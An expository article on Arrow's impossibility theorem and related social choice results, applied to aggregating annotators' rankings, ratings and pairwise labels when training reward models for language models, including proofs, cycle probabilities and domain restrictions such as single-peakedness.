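# Which Forms of Preference Data Escape Arrow's Impossibility When Every Annotator Counts Equally

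## The aggregation problem and the conditions placed on a rule

Preference aggregation combines several people's preferences into one collective preference. Economists and political theorists study it in the context of voting and welfare. It also arises in training language models, where a developer asks many annotators to judge candidate responses and then trains one model on all their answers. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no procedure for turning people's rankings into a group ranking meets a short list of mild-looking conditions. Whether his theorem applies to a given kind of preference data depends on what people may report and what form the group result must take.

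Suppose three annotators rank three responses to the same prompt, from best to worst:

| Annotator | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | a b c |
| 2 | b c a |
| 3 | c a b |

Majority voting on each pair of responses produces a majority cycle, even though no annotator's own ranking contains one. Response a beats b with the votes of annotators 1 and 3, b beats c with those of 1 and 2, and c beats a with those of 2 and 3. The Marquis de Condorcet found this paradox in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with it. An alternative that beats every other one by majority is called a Condorcet winner, and this example has none.

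Annotators can disagree because they hold different values, as Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, and then there is no common truth for their labels to converge on. The usual training methods treat disagreement as error, which better statistics could reduce. They assume a single true reward that all annotators report with some noise, as Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. When values differ, one has to choose a rule for settling the disagreement, and one can judge each rule by the conditions it meets.

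### The conditions

An alternative is one of the options under comparison, such as response a. A profile is a list of one report from each annotator, such as (abc, bca, cab). The domain is the set of reports an annotator may give. It has six members if annotators must rank all three responses without ties, and thirteen if they may also declare ties. With ties allowed, three annotators can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 different profiles.

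An aggregation rule assigns a collective preference to every profile in the domain. Majority rule, for example, puts x above y when more annotators prefer x to y than y to x. The rule has to cover all 2,197 profiles, even though most will never occur, because the developer picks it before knowing the annotators' preferences.

A social ordering is a collective preference that is complete and transitive. It is complete if it ranks every pair of alternatives, with ties allowed, and transitive if x is at least as good as z whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z. For example, "first a, then b and c tied" is a social ordering. Majority rule on the domain of all rankings does not always produce one, because the majority cycle violates transitivity. A cycle is a problem in practice because the order of the votes decides the winner. If a is compared with b first and the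 winner is then compared with c, c wins. If the first vote is between b and c, a wins, and if it is between c and a, b wins.

Pareto optimality has a weak and a strong form. The weak form requires the collective preference to rank a above b if every annotator prefers a to b. The strong form also requires this when at least one annotator prefers a and nobody prefers b, and it requires a tie when everyone is indifferent. A rule that copies annotator 1's ranking, ties included, meets the weak form but fails the strong one, because it ties a and b when annotator 1 is indifferent between them and the other two prefer a. Arrow thought the unanimity requirement hardly debatable. It may rarely apply in large annotation projects. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) remark in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that full agreement on a comparison becomes less likely as the number of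 raters grows.

Independence (in full, independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA) requires that the collective preference between alternatives depend only on what annotators report about those alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Condorcet's profile with a second one, in which the three annotators report bac, cab and bca. In both profiles, the first annotator prefers a to c and the other two prefer c to a, so an independent rule must rank a and c the same way in both. Majority rule does, since c wins two to one each time, but the Borda count does not. It gives a response two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a last place, then ranks the responses by their totals. In Condorcet's profile all three responses get 3 points, so a and c tie. In the second profile c gets 3 and a gets 2, so c ranks above a even though only the position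 of b has changed.

*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) gives an equivalent formulation of independence that is often easier to work with, in which a rule splits into separate rules, one for each pair of alternatives. Scholars have long disputed whether independence is desirable. Iain McLean defends it, arguing that people can grossly manipulate voting methods without it by misstating their preferences. Gerry Mackie objects that the "irrelevant" alternatives are often relevant in the ordinary sense. He argues that in the 2000 American presidential election, how voters ranked Ralph Nader could well bear on whether the public preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, since Nader was on the same ballot.

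Anonymity, the precise sense in which every annotator counts equally, requires that the result stay the same when annotators swap their reports. If annotators 1 and 2 trade rankings, Condorcet's profile becomes (bca, abc, cab) and the majority counts do not change. Conitzer and colleagues note that a developer might have reasons to drop anonymity, for instance to give more experienced evaluators more weight, or because some evaluators influence others and so do not provide independent evidence. They leave open whether the democratic norm carries over to AI development.

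### Anonymity is stronger than having no dictator

Arrow required only that no annotator be a dictator, someone whose strict preferences the collective preference always follows. This condition is weaker than anonymity, which rules out dictators whenever two annotators can disagree. Suppose annotator 1 were a dictator and preferred a to b, while annotator 2 preferred b to a. The collective preference would put a above b. If the two swapped reports, anonymity would keep a above b, but annotator 1 would now prefer b, so a dictatorship would have to put b above a.

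A rule can have no dictator and still not be anonymous. Suppose three annotators' votes have weights 2, 3 and 4, and the side with more total weight wins each pair. No annotator is a dictator, because any two outweigh the third. If all three take sides, the majority wins, as it would with equal votes, but the weights matter when someone is indifferent. If the first annotator is indifferent between a and b, the second prefers a, and the third prefers b, then b wins by 4 to 3. If the second and third swap reports, a wins by 4 to 3. The rule is not anonymous, because the result depends on who holds which opinion.

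These weights come from *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017), which applies them to sums of utilities instead of votes. In its example, annotators have preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over the alternatives. On the domain that Brandl and Brandt construct, the weighted rule satisfies both Pareto optimality and independence, but no anonymous rule does. So requiring anonymity instead of the weaker condition can leave no acceptable rule.

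A rule can also violate non-dictatorship when the supposed dictator leads nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, a committee member who has no opinions of his own and adopts those of whoever sits next to him. On a committee of three that votes by majority, Zelig and his neighbour always form a majority, so the group always follows Zelig's strict preferences and he meets Arrow's definition of a dictator. Anonymity is closer to what people usually mean by a fair count.

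### What a verdict depends on

Whether a data format escapes Arrow's impossibility depends on what annotators may report, what form the collective result must take, and which pairs or sets of alternatives the independence condition covers.

What annotators can report determines the domain, and even a small restriction can make a large difference. Condorcet's profile is possible if annotators may submit any ranking, but that particular profile cannot arise if something about the responses rules out one of its three rankings.

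An aggregation rule may be required to produce a social ordering, or it may be allowed to produce any relation, including one with cycles. Brandl and Brandt observe that majority rule satisfies Pareto optimality, independence and anonymity, but the relation it produces can contain cycles, such as a beating b, b beating c, and c beating a. If such cycles are acceptable, majority rule meets all three conditions and no other rule is needed.

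One intermediate option is to require strict preferences to be transitive but allow ties to be intransitive. Allan Gibbard showed that, under Arrow's remaining conditions, this leaves only oligarchies, in which the members of some group jointly determine the result and each member can block any strict preference. Anonymity requires that group to include every annotator, so a single dissenter can prevent a from ranking above b. In Condorcet's profile, such a rule declares all three responses tied.

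A third kind of result is a lottery, or probability distribution over responses. A language model already defines one for each prompt, and Conitzer and colleagues point out that annotators can still rank individual responses even if the rule returns a lottery. Asking for only a single winner does not by itself escape the impossibility. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, separates rules that return a full ranking from rules that pick one winner, and theorems much like Arrow's hold for single-winner rules.

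It also matters whether the result must have the same form as the reports. Suppose one annotator ranks a above b and c, which she considers equal, and another ranks a and b as equal, both above c. Both reports have two levels. Strong Pareto optimality requires a above b, because the first annotator prefers a and the second is indifferent. It also requires b above c, because the second annotator prefers b and the first is indifferent. The collective preference therefore has three levels, and a rule restricted to two-level results cannot return it.

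Imposing independence on pairs rather than larger sets makes no difference when the result is a relation on the alternatives themselves. A relation on a, b and c consists of its three pairs, so a rule that is independent on every pair is independent on the triple. The choice does matter for lotteries. Brandl and Brandt impose independence only on sets that contain all lotteries over some group of alternatives. They note that their main positive result becomes an impossibility if one imposes independence on every convex set of lotteries, such as all the mixtures of two particular lotteries.

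### Larger and smaller domains

If the other two settings are fixed, shrinking the domain can make aggregation easier but never harder, which simplifies comparisons between formats.

A rule that meets all four conditions on some domain still meets them when fewer reports are allowed. Social ordering and Pareto optimality must hold at every profile, while independence and anonymity must hold for every suitable pair of profiles. Allowing fewer reports removes some profiles and adds none, so the rule has no new requirements to meet. It follows that if no rule works on a small domain, none works on any larger domain that contains it. For example, an impossibility for strict rankings also holds for rankings that allow ties.

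Non-dictatorship, by contrast, can fail when the domain shrinks. It requires that for each annotator there be some profile in which the group overrules them, and a smaller domain may not contain that profile. Sanver (2007), in *A characterization of superdictatorial domains for strategy-proof social choice functions*, studies the analogous question for rules that pick a winner and never reward misreporting. Some domains permit only dictatorial rules of this kind, although a larger domain permits others. For Arrow's conditions, *Dictatorial domains in preference aggregation* (2007) treats whether an impossibility persists on larger domains as a separate question that needs its own proof. It also shows that, for any number of alternatives, some set of just six strict rankings permits only dictatorial rules, as does every larger set of strict rankings that contains those six. With five alternatives,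 six rankings are 5 percent of the 120 possible.

Enlarging the domain admits more reports of the same kind. Moving from rankings to numerical ratings changes the kind of report, since a rating contains information that a ranking lacks. It also changes the independence condition, because two profiles now agree on a and b only if each annotator gives them the same scores in both profiles, whereas with rankings the same order was enough. An impossibility result for rankings therefore does not by itself establish one for ratings.

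### Reward models

A reward model, typically a neural network, assigns a single number to each response to a prompt. In the basic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two responses and pick the one they prefer. The developer then fits the reward model to these choices, commonly by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, and trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) opens by describing reward models as the interface between aggregated human preferences and the language model. Hollender and Kraiczy connect reward models to social choice by noting that a reward function ranks one alternative at least as high as another exactly when it gives the first a number at least as large. Any two numbers can be compared, and "at least as large" is transitive, so the result is always a social ordering.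 A cycle would need a to score above b, b above c, and c above a, which would make a's score larger than itself. A reward model for Condorcet's three annotators must therefore go against at least one of the three majorities or score the alternatives as tied. The single score guarantees an ordering, but Pareto optimality, independence and anonymity all depend on how the developer arrives at the numbers.

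### The formats

Conitzer and colleagues say that feedback should be natural to give, informative about people's values, and usable in training. Feedback can meet some of these conditions without meeting all three. In their example, sorting responses alphabetically is easy for annotators and convenient for a machine, but it reveals nothing about what anyone wants. Six kinds of feedback are serious candidates.

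| Format | What an annotator reports | Example with a, b and c |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete ranking | An order of all alternatives | b, then c, then a |
| Ranking with a shared structure | An order that fits a pattern common to all annotators | With a, b and c on a line from left to right, any order in which b is not last |
| Approval | A division into two levels | a and b acceptable, c not |
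| Numerical rating | A score for each alternative | a 9, b 7, c 2 |
| Pairwise label | The better of two alternatives | a over b |
| Preference over lotteries | A comparison of probability distributions | b for certain over an even chance of a or c |

Pairwise labels, unlike complete rankings, can be incomplete or contain cycles. An annotator who compares a with b may never see c, and one who labels all three pairs can choose a over b, b over c and c over a, which creates a cycle even before aggregation.

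## Complete rankings

A complete ranking contains everything an annotator could report about the order of the responses, and is the format Arrow studied. His theorem covers three or more alternatives and a finite group of two or more annotators, each of whom may submit any ranking, with or without ties. Under these conditions, no aggregation rule always produces a social ordering and satisfies weak Pareto optimality, independence of irrelevant alternatives and non-dictatorship.

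The 1951 version contained an error. Arrow required the rule to handle every combination of preferences over some set of three alternatives, but not over the full set. Julian Blau found in 1957 that, with more than three alternatives, some rules meet all the conditions as Arrow wrote them. The 1963 edition requires the rule to handle every profile.

An anonymous rule has no dictator, so it cannot meet all of Arrow's other conditions. Proving the anonymous version directly makes it easier to see what each condition contributes.

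### A proof for annotators who count equally

A group of annotators is decisive for a over b if the collective preference ranks a above b whenever everyone in the group prefers a to b, whatever the others report. Pareto optimality makes the group of all annotators decisive for every pair. The proof then finds smaller and smaller decisive groups until it contradicts anonymity. It uses only strict rankings, so forbidding ties would not avoid the impossibility.

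If a group of annotators can decide the order of one pair of responses when everyone else disagrees, it can decide the order of every pair. Suppose the aggregate ranking puts a above b whenever everyone in a group G prefers a to b and everyone else prefers b to a. Take a third response c and any profile in which all members of G prefer a to c, with the others ranking a and c as they like. Now change only the position of b, so that members of G place it between a and c and everyone else places it above both. The aggregate ranking then puts a above b by assumption and b above c by Pareto optimality, so it puts a above c by transitivity. Since moving b changed nobody's order of a and c, independence implies that a ranked above c in the original profile too. G is therefore decisive for a over c, however the others rank them.

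A mirror-image argument shows that G is also decisive for c over b. Here, members of G rank c above a and a above b, while everybody else ranks a below both. Repeating the two arguments shows that G is decisive for every pair. For example, decisiveness for a over c implies decisiveness for b over c, which in turn implies decisiveness for b over a.

Next, a decisive group with two or more members always contains a smaller decisive group. Split the group into two parts, K and L, and give the annotators Condorcet's three rankings:

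| Annotators | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| K | a b c |
| L | b c a |
| Everyone else | c a b |

K and L together are decisive and all prefer b to c, so b ranks above c. Suppose a also ranks above c. Only K prefers a to c, so by independence a ranks above c whenever people divide this way on the two, and by the previous step K is decisive for every pair. Now suppose a does not rank above c. A social ordering is complete, so c ranks at least as high as a. Since b ranks above c, transitivity puts b above a. Only L prefers b to a, so L is decisive by the same argument.

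Anonymity completes the proof. Swapping annotators' names does not change the collective preference, so if one group is decisive, every group of the same size is too. Repeating the shrinking step therefore shows that each annotator alone is decisive. But if one annotator prefers a to b and another prefers b to a, the collective preference would have to rank a above b and b above a, which is impossible. Without anonymity, the shrinking ends at one decisive annotator, who is Arrow's dictator.

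Both steps need at least three responses. With only two, any complete relation is transitive, independence has no other alternatives to exclude, and majority rule meets every condition.

The theorem can also be read as guaranteeing something like a cycle. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* proves that any rule meeting all the conditions except transitivity produces, at some profile, a cycle through every alternative. Some steps in the cycle may be ties, but at least one must be strict. This is worse than a cycle among only three responses, because a fourth response could still beat all three.

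Independence involves comparing a rule's results at different profiles, and some economists have rejected such comparisons altogether. Ian Little argued in 1952 that if people's tastes change, the new collective ordering need not resemble the old one. On this view, a developer with one set of rankings need not care what the rule would have done with another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two 1976 papers, one by Robert Parks and one by Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, prove impossibility theorems for a single profile. In place of independence, they require the collective preference to treat x and y as it treats z and w if annotators divide over the two pairs in exactly the same way. Paul Samuelson ridiculed this requirement because it forbids using any other information about the alternatives, such as who is rich and who is poor. His objection has less force against a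 developer who aggregates rankings without reading the responses, because that developer has no other information to use.

### Asking less of the collective result

In 1963 Arrow defended transitivity by arguing that a group's choice should not depend on the path taken to reach it. Charles Plott showed ten years later that this goal does not require a social ordering, because transitive strict preference is enough, even if ties are not transitive. Amartya Sen had already shown in 1969 that Arrow's other conditions are compatible with this weaker requirement.

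Under the simplest rule of this kind, a ranks above b if someone prefers a and nobody prefers b, and every other pair ties. The rule is anonymous and independent, and it satisfies even strong Pareto optimality. Its strict preferences are transitive. If a ranks above b and b above c, then everyone ranks a at least as high as c, and anyone who prefers a to b also prefers a to c. Its ties are not transitive. If one annotator reports the ranking cab and another reports bca, then c ranks above a, yet b ties with both.

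Sen thought that few people would find the rule attractive. A single dissenter creates a tie, so the rule decides fewer and fewer pairs as annotators are added. Suppose each of fifty annotators independently has a 90 percent chance of preferring a to b. All fifty will prefer a only about once in 200 times. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) gives a sense of how much disagreement to expect. It covers thousands of "elections" with 15 candidates each, in which the votes are rankings from sources such as races, music charts and indicators of city life. Sen's rule would declare a tie on every pair of candidates the votes disagreed about, which was on average about 71 of the 105 pairs in an election. In the elections built from city indicators, it was practically all 105.

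No other rule of this type does better, because every such rule is an oligarchy, in which each member of some group has a veto. Gibbard proved this in 1969, in a paper first published in 2014.

His result also follows from decisive groups. The argument that extends a group's power from one pair to all pairs relies only on strict preferences, so it still works. The shrinking argument fails, because it needs transitivity when c and a may be tied. One can prove instead that if two groups G and H are decisive, so is their overlap:

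| Annotators | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| In both G and H | a b c |
| Only in G | c a b |
| Only in H | b c a |
| In neither | c b a |

If all of a decisive group G prefers a to b and all of a decisive group H prefers b to c, then a ranks above c, even if only the overlap of G and H prefers a to c. The overlap is therefore decisive. It cannot be empty, because then a would rank above c even though everyone prefers c to a. So the overlap of all decisive groups is also decisive. Its members are the oligarchs, and each has a veto. If a ranked above b against an oligarch's preference, the annotators who prefer a to b would be a decisive group without her, which is impossible because every decisive group contains all the oligarchs.

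Since swapping names cannot change who belongs to this smallest group, anonymity makes it include everyone, and for strict rankings only Sen's rule remains.

A developer could require still less: that strict preferences never form a cycle. Some response then always remains unbeaten, but ranking a above b and b above c no longer guarantees a above c. This weaker requirement permits supermajority rules. With m responses and strict rankings, such a rule avoids cycles at every profile exactly when it requires more than (m − 1)/m of the annotators to agree, a bound that John Ferejohn and David Grether published in 1974. This threshold is high enough because a cycle has at most m steps and fewer than 1/m of the annotators would oppose each step. At least one annotator would therefore oppose none of them, so her own ranking would contain the cycle, which is impossible. With four responses and 100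 annotators, a must win at least 76 votes to rank above b. With ten responses, it must win at least 91.

Vetoes return once there are at least as many responses as annotators, because the threshold then reaches unanimity. If five annotators rank four responses, four votes are enough, but if they rank five responses, all five must agree. A project that collects three rankings per prompt therefore gives every annotator a veto as soon as there are three responses to rank. Blau and Rajat Deb proved a version without anonymity in 1977. If an independent rule avoids cycles, treats all alternatives alike and never penalises an alternative for gaining support, then someone has a veto once there are at least as many alternatives as people.

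Supermajority rules also bring back the path dependence that worried Arrow. Suppose a ranks above b and b above c, but a and c tie. If the developer considers all three together, only a is unbeaten. If the developer first compares a with b and discards b, c survives alongside a. A reward model could assign scores that respect both strict preferences, but those scores would also put a above c, which the rule leaves tied. Arrow's theorem implies that no anonymous way of assigning such scores is independent at every profile.

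### How often majorities cycle

A developer who needs a full ordering from complete rankings, with equal annotators and Pareto optimality, must give up independence. One way to limit the violations is to follow the majority whenever majority rule produces a social ordering and to use another method, such as the Borda count, when it does not. If majority rule produces an ordering at two profiles, and each annotator ranks a and b the same way in both, then the hybrid also ranks a and b the same way in both. Every violation of independence therefore involves a profile at which majority rule produces no ordering, and how often violations occur depends on how common such profiles are.

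The standard baseline for estimating this is impartial culture, under which each annotator draws a strict ranking at random and all rankings are equally likely. Three annotators can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. Twelve of these produce a majority cycle: six in which the annotators hold Condorcet's three rankings in some order, and six in which they hold the reversed rankings. That is 5.6 percent. The chance that no response is a Condorcet winner grows with both numbers:

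| Responses | 3 annotators | Very many annotators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

With ten responses and very many annotators, the probability that there is no Condorcet winner reaches 49 percent. When the number of annotators is odd, a missing Condorcet winner always means there is a cycle. With four or more responses, a cycle can also occur among the responses that a Condorcet winner beats, so cycles are more common than missing Condorcet winners.

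Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, study the same probabilities for language models, which can generate any number of responses to a prompt. They say a reward model captures the annotators' preferences if it scores the majority's preferred response higher in every pair. They prove that, when no pair is tied, such a reward model exists exactly when there is no majority cycle. Under impartial culture with at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle among n responses is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for positive constants c₁ and c₂.

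The probability of a cycle rises so fast because every separate group of three responses is another chance for one. With three annotators, each group has a 1 in 18 chance of containing a cycle, independently of the others, so if n responses are divided into groups of three, the chance that no group contains a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). With 99 responses, which form 33 groups, the chance of at least one cycle is at least 84 percent.

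Liu and colleagues also prove an exponential bound for the Luce model, which lets some responses be more popular than others. Each response has a positive weight, and an annotator ranks responses from the top down, choosing the next one with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay within fixed limits, and the bound's constants depend on those limits and on the number of annotators. Condorcet winners also become rare as the number of responses, n, grows. Their probability falls roughly as 1/√n with three annotators and roughly as 1/n with any even number of annotators.

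These theorems hold the number of annotators fixed while the list of responses grows. In the Luce model, a random annotator prefers a response of weight 2 to one of weight 1 with probability 2/3, and most annotators prefer the heavier response in any pair. The population therefore has no majority cycles, and a reward model that scores each response by the logarithm of its weight would represent it perfectly. The cycles come from sampling only a few people. If three responses have weights 4, 2 and 1, a panel of 101 annotators has less than one chance in a thousand of contradicting the population's majority on any pair. Hiring more annotators would remove most cycles of this kind, but not cycles that exist in the population because people hold different values. Liu and colleagues leave open what happens when the numbers of annotators and responses both grow.

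Their criterion is also strict. The 99 responses form 4,851 pairs, and a single cycle anywhere counts as a failure of the reward model. They leave the size of the resulting error for further work and acknowledge that people usually rank only a few responses. For three responses, they simulated random divisions of a population among the six possible rankings and found cycles in about 6 percent of the divisions.

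Other random models give very different results. *Map of Elections* (2024) examined 480 synthetic elections generated in many different ways and found a Condorcet winner in 264. These included only one impartial-culture election, but almost all the elections from several more structured models. Real preferences also depart from impartial culture. *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (2020) compared the two on a related question, how often elections are tied, and found clearly different patterns.

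In political elections, cycles at the top are rare. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, found a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 American ranked-choice elections and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish ones. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023), whose data may overlap with theirs, reports that 13 of 1,171 elections, or about 1 percent, had no Condorcet winner. According to *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023), that election in Oakland, California, was the first documented one without a Condorcet winner in which voters could rank every candidate. The only earlier American case it mentions is a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis.

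The rates are higher outside politics. Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 online polls, and about 26 percent had no Condorcet winner. Some of these may have had a tie rather than a cycle, as ties are more likely when few people vote. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) avoids this ambiguity by separating out data sets with tied pairs. It covers 354 data sets without ties from PrefLib, a public library of preference data that ranges from sushi to Formula 1 results. About 17 percent contained a majority cycle, whether at the top of the ranking or lower down.

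*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* reports that 86 percent of the elections built from races, charts and indicators had a Condorcet winner. The rate seems to depend on how similar the votes are. It was about 96 percent where the votes were very similar, as in successive boxing rankings, but only 37 percent for cities. There, each vote ranks the cities by one indicator, and the indicators conflict. For example, big cities tend to have plenty of healthcare facilities but also a lot of pollution. Annotators who judge responses by different values may be more like these indicators than like voters in a Scottish council election.

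Nobody seems to have published a count of majority cycles among the annotators of a language-model dataset. Such a count would require at least three people to judge all pairs of the same three or more responses, for many prompts. It would also need enough people per prompt to distinguish a cycle in the population from one that arose by chance in a small panel.

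## Rankings with a shared structure, such as a left-to-right order

The proof of Arrow's theorem requires that annotators be free to submit any ranking, because each step uses a particular combination of rankings. A developer may know enough about the responses to exclude some rankings in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the range of combinations a rule must handle as a measure of how much one knows or assumes about people's preferences before asking them. If that knowledge excludes the right rankings, majority rule satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions and still counts every annotator equally.

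### Single-peaked rankings

Suppose four responses differ mainly in length, from a, the shortest, to d, the longest. Each annotator has a favourite and, on each side of it, prefers the responses nearer to it. Such rankings are called single-peaked, an idea the economist Duncan Black introduced in 1948. More exactly, a ranking is single-peaked with respect to a left-to-right order if the annotator never ranks a response below both a response to its left and a response to its right. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2008) illustrates the idea with the American presidential election of 2000, in which Ralph Nader stood furthest to the left and Pat Buchanan furthest to the right. Between them, Al Gore stood to the left of George W. Bush. Gore's supporters might put either Nader or Bush second, but would be unlikely to put Buchanan above Bush.

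Here are five annotators whose rankings all fit the order from a to d:

| Annotator | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | a b c d |
| 2 | b a c d |
| 3 | b c d a |
| 4 | c b a d |
| 5 | d c b a |

Majority rule ranks b first, then c, a and d, an ordering that none of the five annotators reported. From left to right, the annotators' favourites are a, b, b, c and d, and the middle one is b. Annotators 1, 2 and 3 have favourites at b or to its left, so all three prefer b to anything on its right. Annotators 2 to 5 have favourites at b or to its right, so all four prefer b to a. Response b therefore beats all the others. With b deleted, the rankings are still single-peaked and their favourites are a, a, c, c and d, with c in the middle, so c beats both a and d. With c deleted as well, a beats d by three votes to two. Each response beats all those ranked below it, so there is no cycle. The same procedure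 works for any odd number of annotators and any number of responses.

Majority rule can violate Arrow's conditions only by failing to produce a social ordering. With an odd number of annotators whose rankings fit a shared left-to-right order, it always produces one, so it meets all the conditions. The developer needs to know that a left-to-right order exists, but not what it is.

### Even numbers of annotators

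With an even number of annotators, ties can break transitivity. Suppose a, b and c lie on a line in that order, and two annotators report the rankings abc and bca. Both prefer b to c, but they disagree about a and b and about a and c. Majority rule then ranks b above c but ties a with both, which is not a social ordering because the ties are not transitive.

Sethuraman, Teo and Vohra (2006), in *Anonymous monotonic social welfare functions*, mention a simple repair for an even number of annotators, which is to add one fixed ballot from the domain and take the majority of the resulting odd number of ballots. With the fixed ballot cba, the two annotators' result becomes b, then c, then a. The extra ballot belongs to nobody, so annotators can still swap reports without changing the outcome. Independence still holds because the fixed ballot orders each pair the same way whatever the annotators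 report, and the ballot cannot outvote a unanimous group.

The fixed ballot has to fit the same line as the annotators' rankings. If the developer added cab instead, the three ballots would be Condorcet's profile. Adding a fixed ballot also gives up neutrality, the requirement that a rule treat all responses alike, because that ballot settles every tie, which with two annotators means every disagreement. Dasgupta and Maskin instead assume so many voters that an exact tie is unlikely. They find it unappealing to assume an odd number of voters, since that presumably holds only half the time.

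Adding more fixed ballots to majority rule gives other rules. Suppose n annotators may report any ranking that fits a given left-to-right order. Hervé Moulin proved that an anonymous rule that meets Arrow's conditions, returns no ties and never lowers a response because it gained support must be majority rule with n − 1 fixed ballots added. Three annotators need two such ballots. If these are abc and cba, they cancel, which leaves ordinary majority rule. If both are abc, a ranks above b unless all three annotators prefer b. Sethuraman and colleagues extend Moulin's result to every set of allowed rankings that contains some ranking and its reverse but no Condorcet cycles.

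### When majority rule is transitive

A left-to-right order is only one of the structures that prevent majority cycles. The six strict rankings of three responses split into two groups that each produce a cycle: Condorcet's abc, bca and cab, and their reversals cba, acb and bac. For an odd number of annotators, at least three, majority rule is transitive at every profile of allowed rankings exactly when, for every three responses, at least one ranking from each group is ruled out.

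To see that this is enough, suppose majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Each majority contains more than half of the panel, so any two share an annotator. Someone in the first and second majorities ranks abc, someone in the second and third ranks bca, and someone in the first and third ranks cab, so the domain contains a whole group. The same argument covers longer cycles, because without ties, any majority cycle among more than three responses implies a cycle among three of them.

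The nine ways to remove one ranking from each group correspond to the nine possible statements that a certain response is never best, never in the middle or never worst of the three. Removing cab and acb, for instance, means that b is never worst, which is what a line with b in the middle guarantees. Amartya Sen introduced this condition in 1966 and called it value restriction. Different sets of three responses may satisfy it in different ways. In Dasgupta and Maskin's example, the French presidential election of 2002, polls suggested that nearly everyone ranked Jean-Marie Le Pen first or last among the three main candidates, rather than in the middle.

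Value restriction is necessary in the sense that any domain without it allows some profile where majority rule fails. Majority rule can still work on a particular profile that violates value restriction. For example, if three annotators report abc, one reports bca and one reports cab, all of Condorcet's rankings are present, yet the majority ordering is abc.

Sethuraman and colleagues describe another structure, which may fit annotation better than a line. Suppose each response has a score for helpfulness and a score for caution, and any response that does better on one does worse on the other. Each annotator ranks the responses by a weighted sum of the two scores. As weight shifts from helpfulness to caution, each pair of responses changes order at most once. So with an odd number of annotators, the one with the median relative weight is on the winning side of every comparison, and the majority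 ordering is that annotator's ranking. With a third criterion, majority preferences can cycle. If the three criteria rank the responses abc, bca and cab, and three annotators each rank by a different criterion, their rankings form Condorcet's profile.

Sen showed that when annotators can report ties, value restriction still suffices if, for every three responses, the number of annotators who are not indifferent among all of them is odd. In 1969 he and Prasanta Pattanaik found the exact condition, called extremal restriction, for majority rule to be transitive whatever the number of annotators. It requires that, for any three responses a, b and c, taken in any order, if one annotator prefers a to b and b to c, then every annotator who prefers c to a also prefers c to b and b to a. Approvals always satisfy this condition because they sort responses into only two levels, so no annotator can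 strictly rank three responses.

For strict rankings, extremal restriction permits at most one ranking from each of the two groups, so at most two of the six, whereas value restriction permits up to four. Single-peaked rankings can violate extremal restriction, as do abc and bca, whose ties broke transitivity earlier. A developer who only wants every set of responses to contain an unbeaten one can accept more combinations of rankings. Sen and Pattanaik proved that a domain guarantees an unbeaten response exactly when every three responses satisfy value restriction, extremal restriction or limited agreement. Limited agreement means that, for some pair among the three, all annotators rank the same response at least as high as the other.

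### Rules other than majority rule

Other rules may work on domains where majority rule produces cycles. The proof for all rankings shows that a group with the power to decide one pair can decide every pair, but each step uses certain rankings. For instance, the step from a over b to a over c can use abc for the group and bca for everyone else. When the domain lacks such rankings, the group's power may not extend to every pair, and different annotators can control different pairs.

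Ehud Kalai and Eitan Muller used this idea in 1977 to characterise the domains that permit a non-dictatorial rule, and Eric Maskin independently reached a similar characterisation, published in 1979. Kalai and Muller showed that a domain permits such a rule for any given number of annotators exactly when it permits one for two, so it is enough to check whether two annotators can divide control of the pairs without the implications requiring that one of them control every pair.

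Anonymous rules are less simple. Muller claimed in 1982 that if a domain permits an anonymous rule for three annotators, it permits one for every larger number, provided that extra support never hurts a response. Sethuraman and colleagues refuted him with nine rankings of six responses:

| | | |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cbeadf | ceabfd | fabecd |
| dcbaef | aecbfd | adbcef |
| cbdaef | afbced | abfced |

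Majority rule can cycle here. If three annotators submit the rankings cbeadf, dcbaef and adbcef, a majority prefers a to d, d to b, and b to a. With any odd number of annotators, however, another anonymous rule meets all the conditions. It has six default rankings: b above d, b above f, a above e, a above f, c above d and c above e. Only a unanimous vote overturns a default, and the majority decides the other nine pairs. In the example, one annotator prefers b to d, so b stays above d. The majority places a below b and above d, which gives the order b, a, d.

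With two annotators, no anonymous rule works on this domain. An anonymous rule ignores who holds which opinion, so it needs a fixed winner for each pair on which the two disagree. The nine rankings make these choices depend on each other. If d beats a, then b must beat a, b must beat e, b must beat c, f must beat c, a must beat c, and finally a must beat d, which contradicts the first choice. Assuming instead that a beats d leads to the conclusion that d beats a, and allowing ties does not help. Every larger even number of annotators fails too, because they could split into two equal halves, with everyone in each half submitting the same ranking. Adding one annotator can therefore change whether equal treatment is possible.

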